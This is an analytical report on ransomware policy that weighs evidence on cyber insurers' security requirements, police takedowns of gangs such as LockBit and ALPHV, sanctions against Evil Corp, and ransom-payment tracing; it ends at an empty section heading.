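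Insurers' security requirements don't apply to companies without insurance. A British government survey in 2023 found that only 30% of businesses had any cyber cover and 7% had a dedicated policy. Small firms could improve the most under insurers' demands because they tend to have the weakest defences, but they are also the least likely to be insured. Tougher terms can also reduce the number of insured firms. The US had about 270,000 fewer policies in 2021 than in 2020. The data don't show why, but some firms probably gave up cover or lost it.

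### Did the requirements reduce claims?

Companies bought more security products to satisfy insurers. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), published by an insurers' association, cites a survey in which 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In another survey it cites, 76% had invested in their defences to apply for insurance. Security vendors ran both surveys, and the purchases don't show that the products prevented any attacks.

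Insurers had trouble telling which controls worked. An executive at a specialist insurer told the RUSI team that its data did not clearly show that MFA made much difference. This may reflect the limits of the data more than those of MFA, whose effects are better measured outside insurance. Investigators can't always find out how an attacker got in, and lawyers often keep the investigators' reports from insurers for fear of lawsuits. Insurers also asked crude questions. A company that uses MFA for only some accounts can't accurately answer yes or no when asked whether it has MFA.

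Pain and Romanosky also describe a study by Dingchen Ning of US policies that a large broker sold between 2019 and 2022. Insurers chose customers mostly by what the companies reported about their own security, although outside ratings may predict claims better. Insurers managed their risk mainly by capping cover, and a company's security rating had no meaningful effect on its premium. Companies therefore had a strong reason to meet the minimum requirements but little financial reason to exceed them. Ning found no sign that companies became careless once insured, as their security ratings did not worsen and they were no more likely to have an incident.

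Insurers' results improved in 2022, but that is weak evidence of better security. Munich Re's *The impact of re-underwriting cyber* (2024) cautions that it is unclear how much of the improvement came from higher prices, stricter selection of customers or fewer attacks. Munich Re, a German company that insures other insurers, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical insurer whose loss ratio is 150%. In money terms, it might collect $100 million in premiums and pay $150 million in claims. It then triples its prices and keeps the same customers, who have the same defences and suffer the same attacks:

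loss ratio before = 150 / 100 = 150%

loss ratio after = 150 / 300 = 50%

The insurer has gone from a heavy loss to a healthy result without preventing any attacks. It could also have reached the same 50% loss ratio by raising prices by half and preventing half the losses, which would have left $75 million in claims against $150 million in premiums. We can't tell from the loss ratio alone which of these happened.

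If US claims costs per policy had stayed at their 2020 level, the 2.7-fold rise in premiums per policy would alone have cut the loss ratio from 73% to about 27%. To measure the effect of security requirements, insurers would need to track ransomware claims per policy and separate any fall caused by the requirements from a general fall in attacks. Munich Re expected such data to show a significant benefit from stricter selection, but in 2024 it attributed most of the visible improvement to higher prices and fewer attacks. It also thought geopolitics had temporarily reduced attacks, so some of the improvement could disappear.

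Ransom payments fell in 2022 but rose again in 2023, even though insurers were still demanding the same defences, so better security among policyholders is unlikely to explain most of the 2022 fall. It could still have protected those policyholders while criminals earned more from everyone else.

Later claims data don't show a lasting fall in incidents either. The NAIC counted nearly 50,000 US cyber claims in 2024, almost 40% more than in 2023, while the number of policies stayed flat. These claims include data breaches and fraud as well as ransomware, and insurers closed nearly three times as many without payment as with payment. The reporting rules also changed in 2024. The figures don't prove that the security requirements failed, but they are evidence against the view that insurers had ended the harm.

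### The charge that insurance funded ransomware

While insurers were tightening their terms, some officials, researchers and security specialists accused them of helping to finance the crime. Paying a ransom can cost an insurer less than covering weeks of lost business, so critics argued that insurers steered victims towards payment. Insurance also gives a small company access to far more money than it has in the bank, which lets criminals demand more. Critics suspected that gangs sought out insured victims for this reason.

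A ransomware attack on Lake City, Florida, became the best-known example. A city spokesperson told the news organisation ProPublica in 2019 that the insurer had decided to pay. Someone directly involved told MacColl and colleagues that the spokesperson was wrong, that the insurer had attended none of the meetings where the city made its decision, and that the advice had come from an outside lawyer.

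MacColl and colleagues found no strong evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay a ransom. Almost all their interviewees, including incident responders who believed that insurance had fuelled ransomware, said that insurers don't advise victims on whether to pay. Nearly half of the interviewees worked in insurance, so their accounts alone aren't conclusive. But the finding is consistent with Dutch police and incident-response records, in which insured victims paid larger ransoms but did not pay more often.

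Insurers also did little to stop payments. Victims often need their insurer's consent to have a ransom reimbursed, and insurers told the researchers that they agreed only as a last resort. But their policies rarely defined "last resort", and one US broker had never seen an insurer object to a payment. The director of a recovery firm recalled that a few years earlier companies had often paid when they had other options. The charge therefore seems more plausible for the years of lax underwriting than for 2021 and after.

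There is less evidence that ransomware gangs target companies because they are insured. A member of the REvil gang called insured companies some of the "tastiest morsels", but criminals usually choose among victims only after breaking in. Advertisements for access to hacked networks typically list the victim's country, industry and revenue, and the researchers found only one that mentioned insurance.

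Insurance probably mattered more once a gang was inside a victim's network. In a leaked 2021 manual, the Conti group told affiliates to search victims' files for words such as "insurance" and "underwriting". A gang that finds the policy knows how much the insurer will cover. The security company NCC Group studied more than 700 negotiations and found that this knowledge severely limits the victim's room to bargain. Insurance can therefore raise criminals' revenue by increasing the average payment, even if the share of victims who pay stays the same. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, because nobody knows how often gangs find these documents, and gangs seem to set their demands mainly by the victim's revenue.

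Insurance can also help victims avoid paying the ransom. Many small companies have no incident responders, and a policy gives them access to specialists who may know of a free decryption key or be able to repair damaged backups. It also covers lost business, which gives the company more time to decide whether to pay. A director at one recovery firm said that delaying the decision by even a few days made payment less likely. Insurance is less helpful in avoiding payment when the criminals threaten to publish stolen data, because lawyers may warn of lawsuits if the data come out.

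Kidnap insurance, which has existed since the 1930s, shows how much more insurers could do. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* describes how kidnap insurers learned to take control of negotiations, reward good negotiators and avoid competing on terms that would destabilise the market. Cyber insurers had no agreed way to negotiate and often played little part in the talks. Specialists from both fields cautioned that kidnap methods can't simply be copied. For example, a company can't verify that criminals have deleted every copy of its data the way a family can see that a hostage has come home.

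### Falling prices and the arrival of AI, 2023–2026

The price increases did not last. NAIC cites an estimate from the broker Howden that cyber insurance prices worldwide had fallen 22% from their mid-2022 peak. US premiums shrank by 7% in 2024, their first recorded fall. Prices were still falling in September 2026, although Snape (2026) reported in *Cyber rates keep falling* that rising loss ratios might soon stop the decline.

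Cyber insurance prices have followed the rest of the commercial market even as some of insurers' costs rise, so cheaper insurance doesn't show that attacks have become less dangerous. Prices for commercial insurance of all kinds fell by 5% in the third quarter of 2026, the ninth quarterly fall in a row (Hemenway 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*). Aon's average ransomware claim nearly doubled in 2025, from about $374,000 to $713,000, according to CIO Dive. Lawsuits and other third-party claims have also been pushing up US loss ratios while premiums stay flat (Hemenway 2026, *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium*).

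Before 2020, security requirements disappeared as prices fell. That doesn't seem to have happened again so far. Customers have won higher limits and other improvements in cover, but insurers still ask about security controls and have begun to examine claims more closely. Disputes are often about whether the victim was enforcing MFA at the time of the attack. Customers with strong defences complain that they still don't always get better prices or terms, much as Ning found for 2021 and 2022. This evidence comes mostly from insurers, brokers and consultants, and no public series tracks how strict the requirements are, so some loosening could have gone unnoticed.

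Insured victims also seem willing to refuse payment. The payment rate among GuidePoint's clients fell sharply in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Hinton notes that many of those clients have cyber insurance. The sample is small and doesn't separate insured clients from uninsured ones, but it fits poorly with the idea that insurance leads most victims to pay.

AI-enabled attacks had not yet pushed prices up by October 2026. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had warned of a tenfold rise in cyber risk from AI, but *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) found no sign of this in insurers' prices. The rating agency Moody's also worried about losses outside cyber insurance. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports that cyber risks are spreading into property and liability policies that were not priced to cover them. The chief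 of market performance at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, said that insurers had no baseline scenarios for assessing the risk from AI, and that this risk raised questions about what policies would cover.

Small firms are again the hardest to reach through insurance. By some estimates, only about 20% of small and medium-sized businesses have cyber insurance. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) describes them as slow to buy it even as prices fall and criminals use AI more. Low prices might eventually bring more small firms under insurers' security requirements, but they also leave insurers less money to pay a surge in claims.

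Price cuts can shrink that cushion quickly. In Munich Re's example, a 10% cut raises a hypothetical insurer's loss ratio from 50% to 56%, and a second raises it to 62%. A total cut of 22%, like the one Howden measured, would bring it to 64%. If AI then increased claims costs by half, the ratio would reach 96%, and the insurer would lose money after paying its other expenses. Insurers would then have a strong reason to tighten their terms again. But if they wait for the losses, as they did in 2019 and 2020, the new requirements will come after the harm has begun and will still take about a year to reach every policyholder.

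## Police operations against ransomware gangs

### Colonial Pipeline and the change of priority

Governments changed their approach to ransomware in 2021, at about the same time as insurers. On 7 May 2021, a gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the record of a hearing held a month after the attack, the attackers got in with the password to an old remote-access account that didn't use MFA. They copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and then encrypted the company's office systems. Colonial shut down the pipeline itself to keep the attackers away from the systems that ran it. The six-day shutdown caused fuel shortages and led to an emergency declaration covering 17 states and Washington,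 D.C., according to Axios' *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy* (2023).

Colonial paid 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million. A month later the FBI recovered 63.7 of them, or 85%, but these were worth only about half of what Colonial had paid because the price of bitcoin had fallen. Agents had followed the payment through the public ledger to an address whose private key the FBI held, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that the tracing firm Elliptic thought the recovered coins were the affiliate's whole share and the other 15% went to DarkSide.

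Less than four weeks after the attack, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to give ransomware a similar priority to terrorism, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-U.S. to give ransomware hacks similar priority as terrorism, official says* (2021). Later that year, General Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, said that two years earlier he would have called ransomware a criminal matter for the FBI, but that he now saw it as a national security issue when it affected critical infrastructure (Breaking Defense, *Nakasone Now Sees Ransomware, Influence Ops As 'National Security' Threats*, 2021). In December he publicly acknowledged for the first time that the US military had acted against ransomware gangs, according to Lonergan and Zabierek's *Cyber Command Is in the Ransomware Game* (2021).

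Gangs had been using double extortion for 18 months by the time of the Colonial attack. Check Point Research dates one of the first published cases, a Maze ransomware attack, to November 2019. The change of priority took about three years if we count from the gangs' shift to large organisations around 2018.

The Colonial Pipeline attack probably sped up a change that had already begun. The Justice Department had announced a ransomware task force internally in late April 2021, according to H-ISAC (2021), a group through which health organisations share security information. Cyber Command had reportedly disrupted a network of infected computers used for ransomware before the 2020 US election, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A lack of legal powers explains little of the delay, because American judges had been able to issue a single warrant to search computers in unknown locations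 since late 2016, and several European countries gave their police new hacking powers between 2016 and 2019.

### The main operations

Police were shutting down ransomware operations well before 2021. In 2014, Operation Tovar ended CryptoLocker and led to a website where victims could recover their files, but *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) notes that many other strains followed. Police operations after 2020 were more frequent and hit larger gangs, but most came years after those gangs had become active.

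| Target | First active | Main operation | Time to operation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | 2014 | January 2021 | more than 6 years | Returned after almost a year |
| REvil | April 2019 | October 2021 | 2½ years | Suspected successors within months |
| Hive | June 2021 | January 2023 | 19 months | A gang using its code appeared after 9 months |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | November 2021 | December 2023 | 25 months | Resumed almost at once, closed in March 2024 |
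| LockBit | September 2019 | February 2024 | 4 years 5 months | Site back in 5 days, fourth place in about 2 years |
| Operation Endgame's targets | various | from May 2024 | varied | At least one back within 5 months |

**Emotet** was a *botnet*, a network of infected computers under criminal control. Its operators sold access to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. Police in several countries seized its servers in January 2021. European participants told the Carnegie Endowment that they had expected it to return within months, so they considered its absence of almost a year a success.

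**REvil** faced a series of actions after it attacked customers of the software company Kaseya in July 2021. The FBI obtained a decryption key but held it back for almost three weeks, partly because the FBI was planning an operation and did not want to alert the gang. A free decryption tool came out in September. *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024) dates REvil's last listed victim to 16 October and the seizure of its site to 21 October, so the gang had apparently stopped before the seizure. The Washington Post reported that Cyber Command and a foreign government had earlier hacked REvil's servers. Nakasone declined to discuss the report, according to ABC 17 News' *Cyber Command head says US has carried out a 'surge'*.

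Authorities then arrested REvil members in November 2021, and Russia arrested others in January 2022. The Russian arrests were unusual, since American requests for Russian help had long produced nothing, according to the security company Recorded Future. Some members had probably already moved to other gangs.

The FBI delivered decryption keys to **Hive**'s victims much sooner. Agents broke into Hive's network in July 2022, about 13 months after the gang appeared. Over the next six months they secretly gave keys to more than 300 organisations under attack, and they also gave keys to over 1,000 earlier victims. The FBI said this spared victims $130 million in ransom demands, but the gang must have lost less than that, because many victims would have refused to pay or negotiated. Police seized Hive's servers in January 2023, and its site listed no more victims. Nine months later, a gang called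 Hunters International appeared using Hive's code. Hive's operators said they had sold the code, and Meurs and colleagues treat the two as separate gangs.

The operation against **ALPHV** went much worse. The gang's leak site went offline on 7 December 2023 and showed an FBI banner on 19 December. Arete, an incident-response firm, thought the site was down for good. Within hours the gang regained control of it, and later listed 64 more victims. The gang's leader also told affiliates they could attack hospitals, which the gang had previously forbidden.

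In February 2024 an ALPHV affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims. Hospitals and pharmacies went weeks without normal payments, and the attackers stole data on about 190 million people. The company's owner, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million. ALPHV's operators kept the whole payment, including the affiliate's share, and shut the gang down in March. The police operation didn't prevent one of the most harmful ransomware attacks on record, though the attackers might have targeted a health company even without it. Meurs and colleagues list ALPHV as a possible successor to DarkSide, so some of the same people may have been behind the attacks on Colonial and Change Healthcare.

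**LockBit** was the largest gang, with 20–30% of all victims on leak sites. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* reports that it had more than 190 affiliates. In February 2024, police from ten countries seized 34 servers, froze 200 cryptocurrency accounts and made two arrests in Operation Cronos, according to Dark Reading's *How Law Enforcement's Ransomware Strategies Are Evolving*. They also took over LockBit's leak site and used it to publish the gang's internal conversations.

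LockBit had a new site running in five days, but its business took far longer to recover. It launched a new version of its ransomware in September 2025 and listed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, the fourth-highest total of any gang, according to Check Point Research. Some of those listings may be recycled or false. Even if all are real, they make up less than 8% of the quarter's victims, about a third of LockBit's former share.

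**Operation Endgame** is a continuing European and American campaign against the tools that criminals use to get into networks. In its first round, in May 2024, police took down more than 100 servers behind several kinds of malware that install other malware, including ransomware. One of these, Bumblebee, was back by October. Police carried out further rounds in 2025. Prices for access to hacked networks show no sign that the campaign made break-ins scarce. A shortage should have raised prices, but they fell by about two-thirds between early 2023 and early 2026, though weaker demand could also have lowered them.

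### How long takedowns work

Meurs and colleagues have the broadest evidence on ransomware takedowns. They compared 29 interventions with leak-site posts from 134 gangs, which named 12,250 victims between February 2020 and March 2024. The interventions included arrests, seizures of leak sites and cryptocurrency, free decryption tools and sanctions. In 12 of the 29 cases, the gang had already stopped or changed its name before the intervention. In the other 17, seven gangs stopped, two changed their names and eight carried on.

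Seizing the leak site seems to have helped. Five of the eight operations that seized an active gang's leak site ended with the gang stopping, compared with two of the nine that used only other measures. The numbers are small, so this could be chance, and police may have seized the sites of gangs that were easier to close. Nine of the 13 experts the team interviewed, including police officers and prosecutors, expected such seizures to be only symbolic.

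Meurs and colleagues found that seven closures in 17 cases was significantly more than none, but gangs also close without police action, so this test doesn't show how many of the closures the police caused. According to Chainalysis figures they cite, the average ransomware strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. That average isn't a fair baseline, because police tend to target larger gangs, which probably last longer. We would need to know how many similar gangs closed over the same period without a police operation.

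*Examining Shocks to Ransomware Groups* (Meurs, 2025) comes closer to this comparison. It followed 176 gangs' leak sites from December 2019 to March 2025 and used a Cox model, which estimates how an event changes the risk that a site shuts down at any given time. Police operations and internal disputes both made sites shut down sooner, and the effect was strongest when a gang experienced both. But how long a site lasts is an imperfect measure of harm, because a gang's affiliates can keep attacking under another name after the site closes.

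The evidence on gangs that keep operating is weaker. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student* reports that they typically have fewer victims afterwards. In the 2024 study, though, the fall was not statistically significant, and the before and after periods had different lengths. LockBit listed 1,574 victims before and 19 after, but the second count covers only two weeks, a rate of almost 500 a year. Victim counts rose for two of the gangs, from 23 to 173 for Avaddon after a free decryption tool appeared, and to several times the earlier number for Cl0p after arrests.

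The most detailed study of any recent takedown is about *booters*, not ransomware gangs. Booters are websites that sell attacks that flood a victim's website or internet connection with traffic, often for about $20 a month. In December 2022, police seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those operating, and in May 2023 they seized 11, nine of them for the second time. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the results with two years of data from four sources: two networks of *honeypots* (decoy servers that record attackers' attempts to use them), alerts from a network security company, and the booters' own weekly attack counts.

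The researchers modelled how many attacks to expect each week from the existing trend and the season, then estimated the change during the weeks after each wave. In their model, a coefficient *β* for a takedown means

attacks with the takedown / attacks expected without it = e^β

After the first wave, attacks recorded by the two honeypot networks fell by about 39% and 43%. The company's alerts for the type of attack most associated with booters fell by 16%, and the booters' own counts fell by 13%. Vu and colleagues put the overall fall at 20–40%. It lasted at most about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect in any of the four sources. Attacks often fall around Christmas, and two of the sources had also shown a significant drop the year before, so the takedown may have reduced attacks by less than these figures suggest.

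Just over half of the 48 booters taken down in the first wave returned, typically within a day, as did all 11 from the second. The new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, but attack numbers recovered, probably because customers found other services. Some of the researchers had helped police choose the targets, which makes their finding of a modest effect more credible.

*Marked for Disruption* (2021) describes an older study of botnets that suggests a similar duration. The study found that most takedowns had minimal effect after six weeks, although those that included seizures did best over the long term.

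Because the effects of each operation are short-lived, it matters how often police act. If one operation cuts attacks by 30% for six weeks, it prevents about 3.5% of a year's attacks (0.30 × 6/52). Keeping attacks down by 30% all year would take about nine operations, each as effective as the first. Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small interventions, but the second booter wave suggests that repeated operations may become less effective.

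The six-week figure shouldn't be applied directly to ransomware. A booter is a cheap website whose customers need little skill and can switch to another in minutes. A ransomware gang has to recruit affiliates who trust it with large sums, and each attack takes much more work, so a gang should recover more slowly, as LockBit did. But ransomware also earns far more money, which gives criminals a stronger reason to return. As with booters, a gang's site can probably return long before its affiliates do, and attacks can probably recover even if the gang doesn't.

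### Fewer attacks

Operations against individual gangs have had little visible effect on the total number of victims. The security consultancy S-RM (2024) suggests that operations against the Netwalker and Egregor gangs in early 2021 could have caused a dip in new victims in the middle of that year. But in the fourth quarter, leak sites named 984 new victims, a record at the time. After the operations against ALPHV and LockBit, the number of active gangs rose by 30% while the number of listed victims stayed about the same, according to SC Media.

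LockBit's own attacks did fall. *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle* (Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues, 2025) tracked the gang's leak site every six hours for 532 days and recorded 1,856 victims. New listings dropped after the February 2024 seizure, surged in May as the gang posted new and old victims, and levelled off after arrests in August. They fell sharply after four more arrests in October and were still falling when the study ended that December. The arrests may have done more lasting damage than the seizure, but their effects are hard to separate because the study covers only one gang and the operations came close together.

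The stronger argument that the 2024 operations worked is that ransom payments fell. ALPHV received about $395 million from 2022 to 2024, according to FinCEN, presumably most of it before the gang closed. That comes to nearly $200 million a year, a little over half the fall in total payments between 2023 and 2024. The closure could therefore explain much of the fall, but only if ALPHV's affiliates didn't earn the same money with other gangs. The fall could also be due to victims' growing refusal to pay, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

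### Lost trust among criminals

A gang that rents ransomware to affiliates depends on its reputation for paying them and keeping their identities secret. In Operation Cronos, police attacked LockBit's reputation by showing that they had been inside its systems, where they could see its affiliates and their negotiations.

It is hard to tell how much of the resulting distrust came from the police. Two leading criminal forums banned LockBitSupp, LockBit's public representative, for his own behaviour, according to the security company Trend Micro. ALPHV's operators harmed their reputation even more when they stole their affiliate's share of the Change Healthcare ransom. The FBI operation may have made them more willing to take the money and leave, since they had less future business to protect.

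Booter users also became more wary. Vu and colleagues found that posts on a large hacking forum expressed more fear of arrest than five years earlier, and that far fewer claimed booters were legal. Britain's National Crime Agency had set up fake booters to make customers suspicious of real ones. Some operators quit, including one who described his income as risky and unsustainable. The number of attacks still recovered, so a loss of trust can push some people out of a market without shrinking it for long.

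### Lost trust among victims

During Operation Cronos, police also found that LockBit had kept stolen data after victims had paid to have it deleted. Before then, many lawyers and incident responders had recommended paying because they thought a gang would delete the data to protect its reputation. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* explains that this advice was based on short-term results, since few victims saw their data published soon after paying.

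The LockBit discovery weakens data-theft extortion more than encryption, because victims can test a decryption key but can't check whether stolen data has been deleted. Among Coveware's clients, the payment rate for data theft alone fell to 15% in the second quarter of 2026, a historically low rate. Coveware says victims have become more aware of how badly things can go after they pay. But its clients' overall payment rate had been falling since 2019, so the LockBit discovery can have contributed only to the later part of the decline.

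LockBit's victims also seem to have become slower to pay. LockBit removed some victims' names from its site before the deadline for publishing their data, probably because they had paid. Before February 2024, it removed many of these names more than ten days before the deadline. Afterwards, it removed almost all of them in the final five days. Pa Pa and colleagues think victims took the threats less seriously and waited to see what would happen. The same pattern could appear if LockBit had started giving victims less time, and some removals may have had nothing to do with payment.

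Some of LockBit's victims benefited directly from the seizure of its site. Just before the seizure, the site listed prices for 83 victims' data, averaging about $905,000. Of those victims, 77 never reappeared. The other six reappeared without a price, so the gang had probably given up on selling their data and published it for free.

### Do takedowns only scatter the gangs?

Critics argue that takedowns break large gangs into smaller ones without reducing the harm. According to Check Point Research, the number of active gangs rose from 51 in early 2024 to 85 in the third quarter of 2025, while the ten largest gangs' share of victims fell from 68% to 57%. By early 2026 the number of gangs had fallen to 71, and the largest had absorbed many of the affiliates. The market has since fragmented again, and lone attackers became the largest category in Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026,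 at 17%.

Scattering a gang can also move its attacks to other countries. More than half of LockBit's victims used to be American, but in early 2026 only about 21% were. A larger share were in countries such as Italy, Brazil and Turkey, which Check Point Research describes as less aggressive towards ransomware operators. LockBit may be trying to avoid American police, but new affiliates from other regions could also explain the shift.

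Supporters of takedowns reply that small gangs earn less, and FinCEN's figures support this for gangs as a whole. The ten largest strains took about $1.5 billion of the roughly $2.45 billion paid from 2022 to 2024, an average of about $150 million each. The other 257 averaged less than $4 million. But these averages don't measure what an affiliate earns after leaving a large gang for a small one. He keeps his skills and may keep his access to victims' networks, so he could earn almost as much per attack as before.

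He may earn less with a new gang, because it has no record of providing working keys and its victims therefore have less reason to pay. It may also have a weaker leak site and fewer experienced negotiators. *Crackdowns and takedowns* (Crooke, 2025) notes that the growth in attacks slowed as large gangs broke up and fewer victims were willing to pay. Payments per listed victim fell by about a third or more in 2025, but that figure covers victims of both large and small gangs. A proper test would compare what similar victims paid to gangs of different sizes.

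The number of listed victims per gang doesn't suggest that the average gang got smaller either. Check Point's counts average about 19 victims per active gang in the first quarter of 2024 and 30 in the first quarter of 2026, although the market had partly regrouped by 2026. The total number of listed victims more than doubled between those two quarters, so gangs' income per victim would have to fall by more than half to offset the increase.

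The operations probably reduced criminals' income for a time, but the evidence that they reduced attacks is much weaker. Victims can also suffer just as much damage when gangs earn less. Large gangs have a reason to make their decryption tools work, because future victims need to believe that paying will restore their files. A small gang that expects to disappear has much less reason to do so. One small gang, Obscura, used ransomware with a bug that permanently destroyed any file larger than one gigabyte, whether or not the victim paid.

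## Sanctions, payment tracing and rules on paying

Governments use police operations to pursue the people behind ransomware, and they have also targeted ransom payments. They have outlawed payments to certain criminals, traced the money, banned some victims from paying anyone and required victims to report attacks. Most of the gangs work from countries that won't arrest them, so in practice these rules mainly bind the victims and the firms that help them pay.

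### Paying someone you can't identify

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business. Paying a ransom to anyone on the list is illegal. Liability is strict, so OFAC can fine a payer who did not know, and had no reason to know, who was receiving the money. In its *Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (October 2020), OFAC explained how these rules apply to ransomware and warned insurers, incident responders and banks that they could break existing law by helping a victim pay. A victim can apply for a licence to pay a listed gang, but OFAC refuses by default.

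OFAC also gave victims a reason to report attacks. If an attacker later turns out to be on the sanctions list, a full and prompt report to law enforcement counts strongly in the victim's favour. A year later, the *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) extended this leniency to companies that had taken steps to improve their security, according to *OFAC Updates Ransomware Advisory* by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

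Suppose a manufacturer with locked files hires a negotiator, who compares the ransomware's code, the ransom note and the payment address with earlier cases. If they point to a sanctioned gang, the manufacturer's lawyer will advise against paying, and the negotiator and insurer will probably refuse to take part. If the attacker remains unidentified, each party must decide how much legal risk to accept. A manufacturer facing bankruptcy might accept a lot, but a negotiator who handles many cases a year has little reason to risk a sanctions case for one fee. The rule therefore probably restrains middlemen more than victims.

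Sanctions only work this way once a gang is on the list, which can take years. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that officials need a high degree of certainty about people who hide their identities. CryptoLocker began infecting computers in 2013, and OFAC listed its developer in December 2016. Attacks with SamSam, a strain that hit the city of Atlanta, began in late 2015 and lasted about 34 months. In November 2018, about when the attacks ended, OFAC listed two Iranians for supporting them.

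British law is similar. Paying a listed party is a criminal offence that can lead to prison, according to *Financial sanctions guidance for ransomware* from OFSI, the Treasury office that enforces British sanctions. Strict civil liability has applied since 15 June 2022, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026). Fines can reach £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater.

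But enforcement has been slow. At one point OFSI had never detected a ransom payment that broke the sanctions, according to The Record's *British authorities have never detected a breach of ransomware sanctions*. Victims may have been obeying the law, or officials may have been unable to see the payments. OFSI's first known investigations of suspected cyber-sanctions breaches came more than five years after the rules took effect, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OFSI investigates first cyber sanctions breaches after five years of dormancy*. Nobody had yet been penalised, so any deterrent effect on British victims came from fear of a possible penalty.

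### Evil Corp after December 2019

Evil Corp, a Moscow gang built around the family of its leader, Maksim Yakubets, is the best-documented test of whether sanctions stop a gang or lead it to hide. It became known for Dridex, malware it used to steal more than $100 million from banks and other financial institutions in over 40 countries. In mid-2017 it began using Dridex to deliver ransomware called BitPaymer to large organisations, according to the National Crime Agency's *Evil Corp* (2024).

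OFAC (2019) added Evil Corp to its sanctions list on 5 December 2019, about two and a half years after the first of these attacks. At the same time, the Justice Department charged two members and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to the leader's capture or conviction, according to FinCEN's *Treasury Sanctions Evil Corp*.

Evil Corp stopped using Dridex, found another way into victims' networks, and by mid-2020 had a new strain called WastedLocker. The security company NCC Group publicly attributed the strain to Evil Corp that June. The sports technology company Garmin reportedly paid WastedLocker's operators $10 million that year, despite the sanctions listing and the public attribution.

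The gang found it harder to keep a strain in use after OFAC's October 2020 advisory. In *To HADES and Back* (2022), the security company Mandiant reported that WastedLocker attacks stopped and closely related strains called Hades, PhoenixLocker, PayloadBIN and Macaw appeared in quick succession. Each new name took programming work and could hide the gang only until investigators recognised the code, which didn't take long. Even so, one PhoenixLocker attack brought in $40 million, the largest ransom on record at the time.

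Mandiant then found the same group of attackers using LockBit. Many unconnected criminals rented LockBit, so the ransomware itself no longer linked an attack to Evil Corp. Investigators had to look at the earlier stages of the break-in, where the attackers still used a familiar chain of fake software updates. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* reports that police later identified Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, Yakubets's deputy, as a LockBit affiliate who had made more than 60 versions of the ransomware and demanded at least $100 million from victims. How much the victims paid is unknown.

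LockBit became less useful as a disguise in May 2024, when the United States, Britain and Australia put its leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, on their sanctions lists. Anyone paying LockBit now risked paying a listed person, whichever affiliate had carried out the attack. This may be partly why LockBit's victims became slower to pay that year. The police discovery that the gang kept data it had promised to delete may also have contributed. Britain did not list Evil Corp's members until October 2024, almost five years after the United States did.

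The National Crime Agency judges the 2019 action a success, saying in *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024) that the gang had found it harder to collect ransoms and that the harm attributed to it had fallen significantly. The agency supported the action, so it is not neutral, and it published no yearly count of the gang's victims or income. But Mandiant also concluded that the gang was having trouble getting paid, and the repeated name changes are hard to explain otherwise.

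The sanctions weren't the only cause, because the criminal charges came at the same time and the gang had begun to split in mid-2019, before either. Its remaining members also moved from attacking many organisations to attacking a few that could pay a great deal. The agency puts Evil Corp's total extortion at at least $300 million, so the single $40 million payment after the listing may be as much as 13% of the total. The evidence suggests sanctions made the business more expensive within about a year but hadn't ended it after nearly five.

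### How investigators trace a ransom

Sanctions lists name people, but the bitcoin ledger records only addresses, which are strings of characters that anyone can create for free. Investigators link addresses to people by following payments.

Suppose a victim pays 10 bitcoins to the address in a ransom note. The next day, 8 go to a second address and 2 to a third. A split like this suggests an affiliate and a developer sharing a ransom. Later, someone spends the developer's 2 bitcoins in a transaction that also draws on three other addresses. Spending from an address requires its private key, so one person probably controls all four. If the other three also received money in 8-to-2 splits, an investigator may have found three more victims.

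The trail is most useful when it reaches an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An exchange that follows identification rules has its customer's name, and police can ask it for records or have it freeze the account. If the money hasn't reached such an exchange, tracing shows police where it is, but they can't seize it without the address's private key, which the FBI had in the Colonial Pipeline case.

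Tracing can fail at any stage. If a victim tells nobody about a payment, investigators may have no address to start from. Criminals can use a *mixer*, which pools many people's coins and pays out different ones, or a *bridge*, which moves value from one cryptocurrency's ledger to another. Some currencies, such as Monero, hide addresses and amounts. Investigators can also wrongly attribute a group of addresses to one owner, because strangers can agree to combine their spending in one transaction. Some exchanges don't ask customers for their names or won't share them with Western police.

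Tracing is also of limited help to a victim trying to obey sanctions. When OFAC listed the two Iranians in the SamSam case, it published two of their cryptocurrency addresses, the first time it had done so. But a gang can create a new address, with no history to check, for every victim. The victim has to decide within days, and the payments that would connect the address to a listed gang may not happen until after the ransom is paid.

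### Sanctions on exchanges and hosting companies

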